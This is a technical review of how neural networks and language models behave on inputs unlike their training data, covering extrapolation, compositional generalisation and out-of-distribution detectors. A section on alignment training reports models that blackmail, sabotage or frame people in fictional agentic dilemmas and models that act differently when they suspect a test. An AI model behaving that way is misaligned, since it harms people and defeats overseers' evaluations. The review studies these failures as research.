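For the larger images, most of the space had a logit around −55, which means the classifier was nearly certain that the image was a 0 and gave a probability of about 10⁻²⁴ that it was a 1. Real test images had logits between −20 and 12. Liu and colleagues sampled hundreds of images from that range and found no recognisable digits. The range may still contain some digits, but they probably make up less than about 1 per cent of it, since otherwise at least one should have appeared in the sample.

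The backgrounds of the sampled images got darker as the logit rose, so the network may have relied partly on brightness. A 1 usually has fewer bright pixels than a 0, so this could explain why the network classifies random noise, which is bright all over, as a 0.

The exact proportions are less trustworthy. Liu and colleagues estimate that images with a logit of 18 are e⁵⁵⁰⁰ times rarer than those near −55, which is impossible because there are only about e⁴³⁴⁷ possible images. They acknowledge having no proof that their method converges on the right answer. They also tried a larger network with 100 per cent test accuracy, which gave some unrecognisable images logits as low as −220, but the sampling had not finished.

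Pearce and colleagues got a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They shrank handwritten digits to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, which allow 2⁸¹ patterns, and trained a network on all ten digits. They then gave it 2²⁷ (about 134 million) random patterns and, for each digit, looked at the five that it most confidently classified as that digit. All 50 were noisy but had features that resembled the digits.

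Both results can hold because they describe different parts of the input space. Pearce and colleagues looked at the top 50 patterns, about one in 2.7 million, while Liu and colleagues looked at typical images for each range of logits. Small pictures also make chance resemblances much more likely. Among 2²⁷ random black-and-white patterns, you would expect about one to match any 27 chosen pixels exactly, which is a third of a 9 by 9 picture. Among the same number of random greyscale images with 256 levels, you would expect an exact match on only three chosen pixels out of 784.

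Noise can also outnumber digits at every level of confidence, even if the network is far more likely to give high confidence to a digit than to noise. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of the possible 28 by 28 images were noise with a logit typical of real digits, there would be about 10¹⁷⁸⁸ such images. A network can therefore respond to the right features and still give high confidence mostly to images without a recognisable digit. The networks differed too, and with only two classes, a crude cue such as brightness may be enough.

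### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, challenged the idea that networks generally become erratic and overconfident on strange inputs. They found that outputs often drift towards one constant as inputs grow stranger. The constant is the best answer a network could give without looking at the input:

constant = the fixed output f with the lowest average loss over the training labels

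Outside its reliable region, an ordinary classifier's predicted probabilities drift towards each class's share of the training data. If 70 per cent of a clinic's training patients were healthy, 20 per cent had an underactive thyroid and 10 per cent an overactive one, those probabilities would drift towards 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight data sets, including photographs, drawings, skin images and product reviews. To measure how much a set of inputs differed from the training data, they trained a simple classifier to separate the two. The easier they were to separate, the closer the network's outputs tended to be to the constant. The evidence from text is weaker because they used only reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. A network is often less confident when it is wrong, so this choice may have produced some of the effect.

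Kang and colleagues trace the drift to how signals pass through the network's layers. A trained layer responds strongly to only a few kinds of pattern. An input without those patterns produces a weaker signal, which shrinks further at each layer until the output depends mostly on the fixed terms that the network adds whatever the input. They calculated the output from those terms alone and found that it was close to the constant.

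This explanation is compatible with the ReLU theorem, because multiplying an input strengthens its signal, whereas an unfamiliar picture of ordinary brightness may produce almost none. Pearce and colleagues argue that diagrams with two input variables are misleading for this reason. In two dimensions, the most obvious way to make an input unfamiliar is to scale it up, and the network has few features to detect. They traced more of the overconfidence they measured to unfamiliar images whose final features match those of familiar images than to extrapolation.

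The drift has exceptions. Adversarial images produced stronger signals than ordinary digits and moved the outputs away from the constant. When Kang and colleagues blurred photographs of faces, the outputs of a network that estimates age drifted as expected, but speckled noise raised its estimates. They suspect that the network responded to the rough texture as it would to wrinkles.

The drift can also end far from the constant. The standard CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues was 95 per cent confident on test images and 83 per cent confident on noise, although the constant for ten equally common classes is 10 per cent. In the network that Liu and colleagues surveyed, most of the input space shows no sign of drift. The network's training data contained roughly equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so the constant would be a logit near zero, far from −55.

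Where the drift does occur, developers can choose the constant output that the network drifts towards. Kang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to predict the reward for each choice: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Ignoring the picture, the average reward for naming any class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the network's constant output favours abstaining. As they added noise to the pictures, the network abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier kept naming classes.

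### Language models

Language models also have default outputs for unfamiliar inputs, and fine-tuning can change them. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) compared copies of Llama 2 7B whose training differed only in the answers supplied for unfamiliar questions. In a multiple-choice test, as the questions became less familiar, one copy's answers approached an even split among A, B, C and D, while another's approached an even split between B and C. With reinforcement learning, one scoring rule led the model to guess randomly on unfamiliar questions, and another led it to abstain.

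Before any fine-tuning, the fallback appears to be the frequency of words. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families, with between 0.4 billion and 405 billion parameters. They found that each model's probability for a next token w splits into two parts:

probability of w ∝ (frequency of w in the training text)^λ × (support for w from the context)

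The exponent λ measures how much the model relies on frequency. If one word is 1,000 times as common as another, frequency favours it by a factor of 1,000 when λ is 1, by about 32 when λ is 0.5, and not at all when λ is 0. These frequencies are also the best constant prediction for a next-token predictor, so this is the drift that Kang and colleagues described, in a different kind of network.

Across 200 encyclopedia passages, λ started high and fell as the model read more of the text. When the researchers shuffled the tokens, λ stayed high regardless of passage length. When they joined two articles, λ jumped at the join and then fell again. Larger models generally relied less on frequency, and in Llama-3.1-70B λ became slightly negative, which favours rare words. Artificially lowering λ improved a small Llama model's results on school mathematics problems, and raising it made them worse,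 so λ affects what the model does.

Shuffling an article makes a language model fall back on common words, but repeating one word can make it more confident than fluent prose does. In *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues, who also surveyed handwritten digits, sampled 25-token texts for the smallest GPT-2 model, which has about 3 × 10¹¹⁷ possible inputs of that length. They grouped the texts by loss, which is low when the model finds each token easy to predict. Texts with a loss above 5 were hard to understand, while those with a loss below 2, which the model scored as most like its training data, consisted of repeated words.

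## How far accuracy extends past the training data

A network may answer correctly even on combinations it has never seen. To measure how often this happens, researchers train a network on some combinations of familiar attributes and test it on the rest. For example, they might train it on red squares, red circles and blue circles, then ask for the colour and shape of a blue square. Thirty-four yes-or-no variables have about 17 billion combinations but only 68 separate values. If a network could learn each value separately and combine them correctly, the exponential number of combinations would no longer be an obstacle.

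### Colours, shapes and digits

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reports tests of this kind on pictures with two labelled attributes, such as an object's colour and shape. Each attribute has n values, which gives n × n combinations. In training, each value appears with k values of the other attribute, so a network learns from n × k combinations. It is then tested on the remaining n × (n − k), where it has to name the value of each attribute.

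Each attribute had three values, and each value was paired with two values of the other attribute in training. The networks therefore trained on six of the nine combinations and were tested on the other three. They were almost perfect on the combinations used in training, but accuracy on the new ones fell by between 27 and 95 per cent. For handwritten digits in colours they had not been paired with, the fall was about 78 per cent. In every dataset, however, accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only 3 to 17 per cent.

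When each value had a single partner, the networks were trained on three combinations and tested on six new ones. Uselis and colleagues raised the number of training pictures from 7,500 to 30,000, and to as many as 120,000 for two collections, but accuracy on the new combinations was still 60 to 80 per cent lower. More pictures of the same three combinations could hardly have helped. If every 3 is red and every 7 is blue, a network can label both correctly using only colour, and another thousand red 3s would fit that rule as well as the correct one.

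More combinations did help, even when the total number of pictures stayed the same. As the networks saw a larger share of the grid, they went through roughly three stages:

| Share of combinations in training | What the network's features contain | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Unreliable cues to each attribute | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | Enough information to identify each attribute | 60% to 80% |
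| Over 75% | Separate contributions from each attribute, which add up | Above 90% in most collections |

In the last stage, a network's internal description of a picture is close to a sum of one part for the colour and one for the shape. The description of a blue square then follows from three pictures the network has already seen:

blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle

Uselis and colleagues prove that if descriptions add up exactly in this way, and the parts for different values are sufficiently independent, a simple classifier needs to see each value with only two partners to get every new combination right. With ten colours and ten shapes, training on 20 combinations would be enough to classify the other 80 correctly. The theorem assumes that the network already has such descriptions. In the experiments, networks trained from scratch developed them only after seeing most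 of the grid, so a network may need much more data than the theorem requires.

Earlier training on other pictures can supply some of these features. The researchers took CLIP and DINOv2, two large networks already trained on huge numbers of images, and fitted classifiers to their features with two partners per value. In each collection, the best network recognised at least one attribute in new combinations more than 90 per cent of the time. CLIP did better on colour and DINOv2 on shape, and neither was perfect. Even LAION-400M, a huge set of captioned web pictures, contains few or no examples of some plausible pairings, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple".

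These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each network's best version by its score on the test combinations. They also don't show how the requirement grows with the number of attributes. With only two labelled attributes, every pair of values is a full combination, so the experiment can't distinguish a need for three quarters of all pairs from a need for three quarters of all full combinations. A developer could supply that share of pairs, but for 34 yes-or-no variables, that share of full combinations would be 13 billion cases.

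### Sentences for a robot

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) went beyond pairs by testing a simulated robot on commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. The researchers trained the robot on a third of the possible commands and tested it on the others, using vocabularies of three sizes. The table compares results for the largest and smallest vocabularies with those from the three-value picture tests.

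| Experiment | Possible combinations | Trained on | Tested on | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, one partner per value | 9 | 3 | 6 | Accuracy 60–80% lower |
| Pictures, two partners per value | 9 | 6 | 3 | Accuracy 27–95% lower |
| Robot, 4 verbs, 4 adjectives, 3 nouns | 48 | 16 | 32 | 29% success |
| Robot, 6 verbs, 6 adjectives, 5 nouns | 180 | 60 | 120 | 85.1% success |

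The robot did much better with the large vocabulary, although it had trained on the same share of the possible commands. One reason may be that each verb appeared in about ten training commands instead of four. The training commands would also have covered a larger share of the word pairs. If the researchers chose the commands at random, they would have missed about a tenth of all word pairs with the large vocabulary, compared with more than a fifth with the small one. The experiment changed the number of words and the number of training commands together, so it can't separate their effects. But the result counts against the idea that a larger attribute space must make new combinations harder.

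### Tasks assembled from modules

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested how the amount of training has to grow as the number of combinations rises. They built artificial tasks from M modules, each a table of network weights. For each task, they chose up to K modules, multiplied each by a strength between 0.5 and 1, and added them together. The sum is a small network that turns 16 numbers into 16 others. The learner receives the 16 input numbers and a description of the task, and has to reproduce the network's output.

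With 16 modules and up to three per task, there are 696 possible selections, even before the strengths vary. The total grows roughly as M to the power K, where M is the number of modules and K is the maximum number per task, so it is exponential in K. Redhardt and colleagues withheld different shares of the tasks and counted a network as successful if it accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variation in outputs on those tasks. The number of training tasks needed for success grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks also did better on withheld tasks, although their extra capacity would have let them memorise more of the training tasks.

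After enough training, the form of the task description made little difference to accuracy. For the family with 16 modules, the researchers tried six descriptions, including one that named the modules in words and one that gave only examples of the task's inputs and outputs. With each of them, the learner eventually accounted for 95 to 100 per cent of the variation on withheld tasks. In a second family of tasks, a learner had to choose good moves in a grid world for someone with several preferences at once, and it scored 82 to 92 per cent.

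What made the most difference was which tasks the researchers withheld:

- If they withheld every task that used a certain module, the learner did poorly on tasks with that module, which it had had no chance to learn.
- If they divided the modules into two groups and never mixed the groups in training, it did poorly on tasks that mixed them.
- If a few modules were rare in training, accuracy dropped noticeably, perhaps because the learner could memorise the few tasks that used them.
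- If a few modules were especially common, no harm resulted, as long as the others still appeared often enough.

The failure with separate groups occurs because two different sets of modules can produce identical outputs on every training task but different outputs on tasks that mix the groups. Both sets are therefore in the version space, and the mixed tasks lie outside the agreement region.

Redhardt and colleagues conclude that more data leads to success on new combinations, while Uselis and colleagues conclude that more data is not enough. These conclusions are compatible because the first group added new tasks, while the second added more pictures of combinations already in the training set. An older study of language, *-CFQ* (2020), measured how well networks turned questions into a formal representation of their meaning. Larger training sets kept improving the results on new combinations,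 but these remained difficult at every size the researchers tried.

The modular tasks are much more controlled than real data. Their inputs came from the same range in training and testing, so only the selection of modules was new. The researchers also knew what the modules were, and could make sure that each one appeared often and in many different combinations. Nobody has a list of the modules that make up photographs or medical records. Still, some evidence suggests that the same considerations apply to realistic networks. When Redhardt and colleagues asked four image generators for subjects such as an animal in an unusual colour, the generators succeeded more often on the kinds of request whose separate parts were easier to read from the generators' internal activity.

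### Shifts that nobody designed

In ordinary use, inputs change for incidental reasons, such as a hospital buying a different scanner or someone installing a wildlife camera in another forest. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared a wide range of models on shifts like these. Models that were more accurate in distribution were usually also more accurate out of distribution, and the relation was close to linear after the scores were rescaled. It held for satellite images and wildlife photographs, across different kinds of network and amounts of training data.

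This finding helps someone choose between classifiers, but the better one may still be unreliable on the new inputs. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, BiT was far better than ResNet-50 on ObjectNet pictures but still misclassified almost half of them.

The relation also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found it weaker for some artificially damaged pictures and for images of tissue from different hospitals. Teney and colleagues later reported real data sets on which accuracy inside and outside the distribution sometimes moved in opposite directions. The skin-cancer classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks shows how this could happen. Suppose using the ink raises accuracy from 85 to 92 per cent at the hospital that supplied the photographs. The classifier that relies on it most will outperform the others there, but may do worse than all of them at a hospital where doctors don't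 draw on the skin.

A test can also seem to lie outside the training data when it doesn't. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, studied more than 700 tasks in which models predict properties of materials. For some tasks, they removed every material containing a certain element, trained a model on the rest and tested it on the removed materials. For others, they left out a row or column of the periodic table, or one type of crystal structure. All of these tests are out of distribution by the usual standard.

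The models did well on many of the tasks, but most of the test materials lay in regions that the training data already covered well. A model trained without iron compounds may still have been trained on many compounds of cobalt and nickel, and iron compounds may fall among them in the features it uses. The models did poorly on the tasks whose materials lay outside these regions, and more data or longer training helped little or even made the results worse. An average over all 700 tasks would therefore have overstated how well the models extrapolated. Bonnasse-Gahot reached a similar conclusion for images.

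A classifier can be accurate on a whole category that was absent from its training data, so the absence alone is no reason to reject its answer. But success on one absent category is weak evidence of success on another, which may not closely resemble anything in the training data.

### Chains of reasoning

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice known as chain-of-thought reasoning. If each step is familiar, a model might reach correct answers to problems far from any it has seen. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with short strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations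 in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

Zhao and colleagues trained models to carry out sequences of operations, with only four sequences possible. Models that had practised the test sequence got the whole chain right every time. Models trained only on the other three got it right 0.01 per cent of the time, even though they had practised both operations in it. When one of the operations was new, the models never got the chain right.

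| Sequences in training | Sequence in the test | Reasoning correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except "move, then move" | Move, then move | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except "replace, then replace" | Replace, then replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| Only "replace, then move" | Move, then replace | 0% | 100% |
| Only "move, then replace" | Replace, then move | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the models wrote correct reasoning and then a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models followed the most similar sequence from training. The same cause explains the last two rows, where the models wrote a wrong intermediate string and then the right answer. The two operations give the same result in either order (APPLE becomes CCYRN both ways), so a model that kept to its usual order still reached the right answer. Grading only the answers would have given it full credit for a method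 it had not learned.

The paper also offers a theorem. If the loss on any problem is between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B × Δ + B × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples and Δ is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the training and test distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. This is a ceiling on the loss, so it doesn't show that a model must fail when Δ is large. In a test that contains only withheld sequences, Δ is 1, and the ceiling is at least 2B, twice the largest loss there can be. The theorem then allows any result from complete failure to perfect accuracy. It would apply equally to the modular tasks, on which networks did succeed.

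The experiments are clear, but they use very few parts. With only two operations, a model sees each one in very few contexts, so training does little to make it learn them as separate tools. The picture networks with three colours and three digits failed in much the same situation. Adding about 15 examples of the missing sequence in every 100,000 was generally enough for the models to learn it quickly. This would make sense if they had already learned most of what they needed and lacked only evidence about how the parts fit together.

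Zhao and colleagues argue that the pattern is general. They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch, and also ran experiments on two existing open models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. Training from scratch let them control exactly what was in the training data, which is impossible with a model already trained on much of the internet. But it also removed the varied data from which a large model could learn how to combine steps in general.

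We can't assume that the strongest models in late 2026 fail in the same way. They have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and computers have checked the proofs, so their reasoning can reach correct results that no training text contained. These proofs don't measure reliability, because a system can make many attempts and use a proof checker to reject the bad ones. It is also hard to say how far a new proof lies from the training data, since most of its individual steps may be familiar. Current models may also write out only part of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A test that compares written steps with a reference solution would miss that ability.

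### Training that is meant to shape conduct

Developers also train language models to behave well, but can't include every situation in which a model might behave badly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies how such training at Anthropic carries over to new situations. Its main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma in which it acts on its own, with access to tools, and can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 per cent of the time on average.

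The obvious remedy was to train the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well. The table shows the results of this and the alternatives, along with the amount of training text in tokens.

| Additional training | Tokens | Unethical choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and better reasons for it | 30 million | about 3% |
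| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of advice worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas similar to the tests, with about a twenty-eighth of the text, although the advice resembled the tests much less. In the advice examples, a person describes an ethically difficult situation and the model only talks to them, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake. The quality of the answers was crucial. A model drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. Without the rewriting step, the rate of unethical choices was 19 per cent, almost as high as with no additional training.

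Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test score but made it less informative about behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit that looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behaviour, while training on the dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, hardly ever used blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

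In one experiment, training on texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories were not written with blackmail in mind. The benefit persisted after a later stage of reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from a similar idea. Training a model on documents meant to make it less aligned had that effect only in settings close to those documents, and the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. In more realistic tests of chat and independent work, models trained on aligned documents did not differ substantially from models trained on misaligned ones.

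The two companies used different models, documents and tests, any of which could explain the disagreement, but the difference in later training seems especially important. Kutasov and colleagues checked whether the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, which would tend to preserve the benefit. OpenAI's model went through training for reasoning instead. Documents may therefore have a lasting influence when later training encourages the same behaviour, and little when it is about something else.

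In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models generalised from the fine-tuning examples to different values. Many principles are compatible with the same set of good actions, just as many rules are compatible with the same labelled cases. Explaining the actions rules out some of these principles, which may be why Kutasov's examples with reasons worked so much better than those without.

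These results do not show that broad transfer is the normal outcome. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some earlier results had already suggested this. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a fictional dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

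Test results may also not carry over to real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about what they are being tested for, and reports that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use, so the scores were a more reliable guide to how the models ranked than to how well each one would perform, as with the image classifiers that Miller and colleagues studied.

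### What carries over

The evidence for transfer is strongest for new combinations of parts that each appeared often in training, alongside many different other parts. The reliable region can then be far larger than the set of combinations in the training data, so a count of possible cases can make it look smaller than it is. Evidence for transfer to a new category is strong only when the training data include closely related categories. Training a model on principles and reasons for good behaviour has generalized further than training on examples alone, but only in some models and tests. A list of attribute values that are rare or never occur together in the training data is therefore a better guide to where a classifier is likely to fail than the share of the attribute space that the data cover.

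## Whether a system can tell that an input lies outside

If a classifier tends to fail on values and combinations missing from its training data, a program could record what it has encountered and warn its user about anything new. Compton and colleagues built such a program in the 1990s and called the behaviour prudence. Detectors for neural networks now use a numerical score for the same purpose. Both methods catch many unfamiliar inputs, but they often miss those that differ from familiar ones in a way nobody anticipated.

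### Warnings from a rule system

Compton and colleagues worked with ripple-down rules, which an expert corrects by adding exceptions. For each path through the rules, the program stored every value that each variable had taken in the cases on that path, or just the lowest and highest values for numeric variables. It gave a warning when a new case had a value outside this record. If everyone on a path had been between 20 and 60 years old, a 75-year-old would trigger a warning even if no rule mentioned age. When the expert accepted the program's conclusion, the program added the new value to its record. When the conclusion was wrong, the expert wrote a new rule, and its record began with that case.

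Testing this on thousands of cases would have taken a human expert too long, so a second program replaced the expert, using rules that a learning algorithm had derived from the data. The system started with no rules and processed 21,822 thyroid cases, with Garvan ES1's interpretations as the correct answers. Compton and colleagues ran the same test on 3,196 chess endgames and 958 finished games of tic-tac-toe.

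| Test | Errors without a warning | Undetected errors, as a share of all cases | Needless warnings, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid, expert corrects every error | 8% | 0.2% | about 15% |
| Thyroid, expert corrects only flagged errors | 14% | 0.4% | about 15% |
| Chess | 19% | 0.3% | 7% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 28% | 1.5% | 14% |

On the thyroid data, a person would have had to check 17 to 18 per cent of cases, and about one warning in seven would have flagged a real error. That is much less work than checking every case, especially for a system that was still learning its rules.

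Compton and colleagues examined the 47 thyroid errors that the program missed when the expert corrected every error. Nearly all involved patients with almost normal results. One slightly abnormal result doesn't change a diagnosis of "normal", but several together can. The program had already recorded each slight abnormality in some healthy patient, so only the combination of values was new. Tic-tac-toe is harder still, because each square can only be X, O or empty, and its significance depends entirely on the other squares.

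Pooling the records made this worse. When the program kept one record for each conclusion instead of one for each path, it missed 52 per cent of the thyroid errors. Several paths can lead to the same conclusion, and a value that is unusual on one path may be common on another.

One remedy is to record pairs of values, much as Colomb's grid of counts does, and to warn when a new pair appears. Compton and colleagues expected pairs to be enough for laboratory data but thought tic-tac-toe would need triples. Checking combinations produces more needless warnings, because each case with 32 variables contains 496 pairs and 4,960 triples, and any of them might be new for no important reason.

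In an earlier study, a human expert rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, and the program flagged every error. It also gave needless warnings on about 40 per cent of cases, because the data included many variables unrelated to the thyroid. Compton and colleagues think the program caught every error because the human expert wrote better rules than the simulated expert. The human expert found most of the false alarms easy to dismiss. For instance, a record high TSH level is no reason to doubt a diagnosis of an underactive thyroid, because it makes that diagnosis more likely. The researchers proposed a second set of rules to suppress such warnings but had not tested it.

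### Scores from a neural network

Most detectors for neural networks turn each input into a single number, S. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system abstains if S falls below it. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence:

S = the largest of p₁, p₂, …, pₘ

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. Because the softmax uses only the differences between logits, this score can be high even for an input that resembles none of the classes.

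The energy score keeps the information that the softmax discards:

S = T × ln(exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₘ/T))

where z₁ to zₘ are the logits and T is a constant, often 1. For the earlier picture with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, the energy score is 2.57. Subtracting 100 from each logit leaves the confidence at 69 per cent but lowers the energy score to −97.43. The score is useful only if unfamiliar inputs do produce low logits, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that. In a ReLU network, logits can even grow without limit as an input moves away from the training data.

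Other detectors use the network's features, usually the list of numbers e(x) in its last hidden layer. The developer calculates the average features μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary and how they vary together. The score is then

S = −(smallest value, over all classes c, of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c))

The quantity in brackets is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 5 units from the average in only the first feature has a squared distance of 25, but one 5 units away in only the second has a squared distance of 0.25.

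### Why likely images can be foreign

A density model learns p(x), which describes how densely the training distribution covers the inputs around x. A detector can use this seemingly more direct measure to reject inputs with low density, but it can miss foreign images, because the model can assign them higher densities than images like its training images. Li and colleagues recount that several groups, including Nalisnick and colleagues, found this around 2018.

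A model can assign higher density to foreign inputs than to ordinary ones even if it is perfect. For example, a source might produce images in which each of 3,072 pixel values varies independently around an average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A foreign source might have the same averages but half the standard deviation, like photographs with low contrast. Under a perfect model of the first source, a typical foreign image has a density about 10⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical ordinary image. The density is highest at the average image, but the first source almost never produces anything close to it. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, 100 heads is the most likely sequence of 100 tosses, but it rarely occurs.

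Li and colleagues trace the failure to Bayes' rule. The probability that x came from elsewhere depends on the ratio

p(x | foreign source) / p(x)

and a density model supplies only the denominator. In their example, ordinary inputs are numbers spread around 0 and foreign inputs are numbers spread around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although the foreign inputs are mostly on the right. Given one input of each kind, it gives the ordinary one the higher density about 86 per cent of the time. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, would do so 92 per cent of the time.

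A similar conflict appeared in an experiment on real data. Bell curves were fitted to a network's features for ImageNet photographs, and the fit was then deliberately made worse by ignoring how the features vary together and how much each one varies. Detection of outside inputs improved steadily as the fit got worse.

A detector could instead reject inputs with unusually high or unusually low density. This would catch the low-contrast images in the example. But there are several ways to define what is typical, and Li and colleagues point out that the choice can be arbitrary and greatly affect the results. Such a test would probably also let many foreign images through, because Guth and colleagues found that real photographs have a very wide range of probabilities.

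### Current results

Researchers usually report one of two measures. The false acceptance rate is the share of foreign images that pass when the threshold is set to let through 95 per cent of ordinary test images. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary image scores higher than a randomly chosen foreign one, which would be 50 per cent for guessing.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs with 91.5 per cent accuracy. The table shows the result of the best detector for each collection of foreign images.

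| Foreign images | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a collection checked by hand | 16.9% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| Places | 25.3% |
| Species | 40.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures overstate how well detection would work in practice, because the best detector varies between collections and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to choose. But many images in some of the older collections show objects that belong to ImageNet's classes, so a detector is right to accept them.

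The hardest images came from ImageNet itself. From the validation images that earlier annotators had been unable to assign to any of the 1,000 classes, Rozumnyi and colleagues kept 655 whose objects they could identify as something outside those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray. Because these photographs come from the same source as the ordinary ones, a detector can't rely on differences in style and has to recognise that the object belongs to none of the classes.

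They also tested models that match pictures to text, which can compare a picture with the names of the 1,000 classes and with a list of other things the picture might show. When a language model wrote the list by naming things closely related to each class, the best model wrongly accepted about 51 per cent of the foreign images. When the list contained the correct names of the foreign objects, that model accepted only 6 per cent. The model's features therefore contained most of the information needed to reject the foreign images, but a developer would have had to know in advance which objects would appear to use it.

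No type of score is best in every test. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports results for ResNet-50, an older network, on three image collections that differ clearly from ImageNet. The average AUROC was 85.2 per cent for confidence, 89.5 for energy and 74.3 for Mahalanobis distance. But Mahalanobis distance did better than the other two on textures, with 89.8 per cent, though it scored only 63.7 on plants. In tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, newer versions of the Mahalanobis score did best for most of the networks trained on ImageNet.

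A detector trained on examples of foreign images can score very well on the collection they came from but less well on others. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) tested such detectors on other images from the training collection and on images from a new one. For ImageNet networks, a simple detector that used all of a network's features had an average AUROC of 98.9 per cent on the familiar collection and 91.7 on the new one, compared with 89.1 for a score that used no foreign examples. For CIFAR-100, the detector's figures were 94.5 and 74.7 per cent, compared with 80.8 for the score without foreign examples. The training therefore made the CIFAR-100 detector worse at catching new kinds of image, because it had mostly learned to recognise one collection.

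Most warnings from even a good detector can be false when foreign inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is foreign and the detector performs as well as the best one did on NINCO. Among 100,000 inputs, it would flag 83 of the 100 foreign ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. Only about one warning in 61 would be correct, compared with one in seven for the thyroid rules.

### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

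Li and colleagues argue that better scores won't solve the problem, because a classifier's outputs and features don't directly measure whether an input came from a different source. Low confidence means the network doesn't clearly favour one class, and a large feature distance means the features are unusual. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat because the aeroplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs.

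In one experiment, a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 53.7 per cent, barely better than guessing. The network had never needed to learn how dogs differ from cats, so their features overlapped almost completely. A system can also mistake in-distribution inputs for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, which makes a network unsure of the label. Confidence and similar scores separated these photographs from out-of-distribution images with an AUROC of only about 60 per cent.

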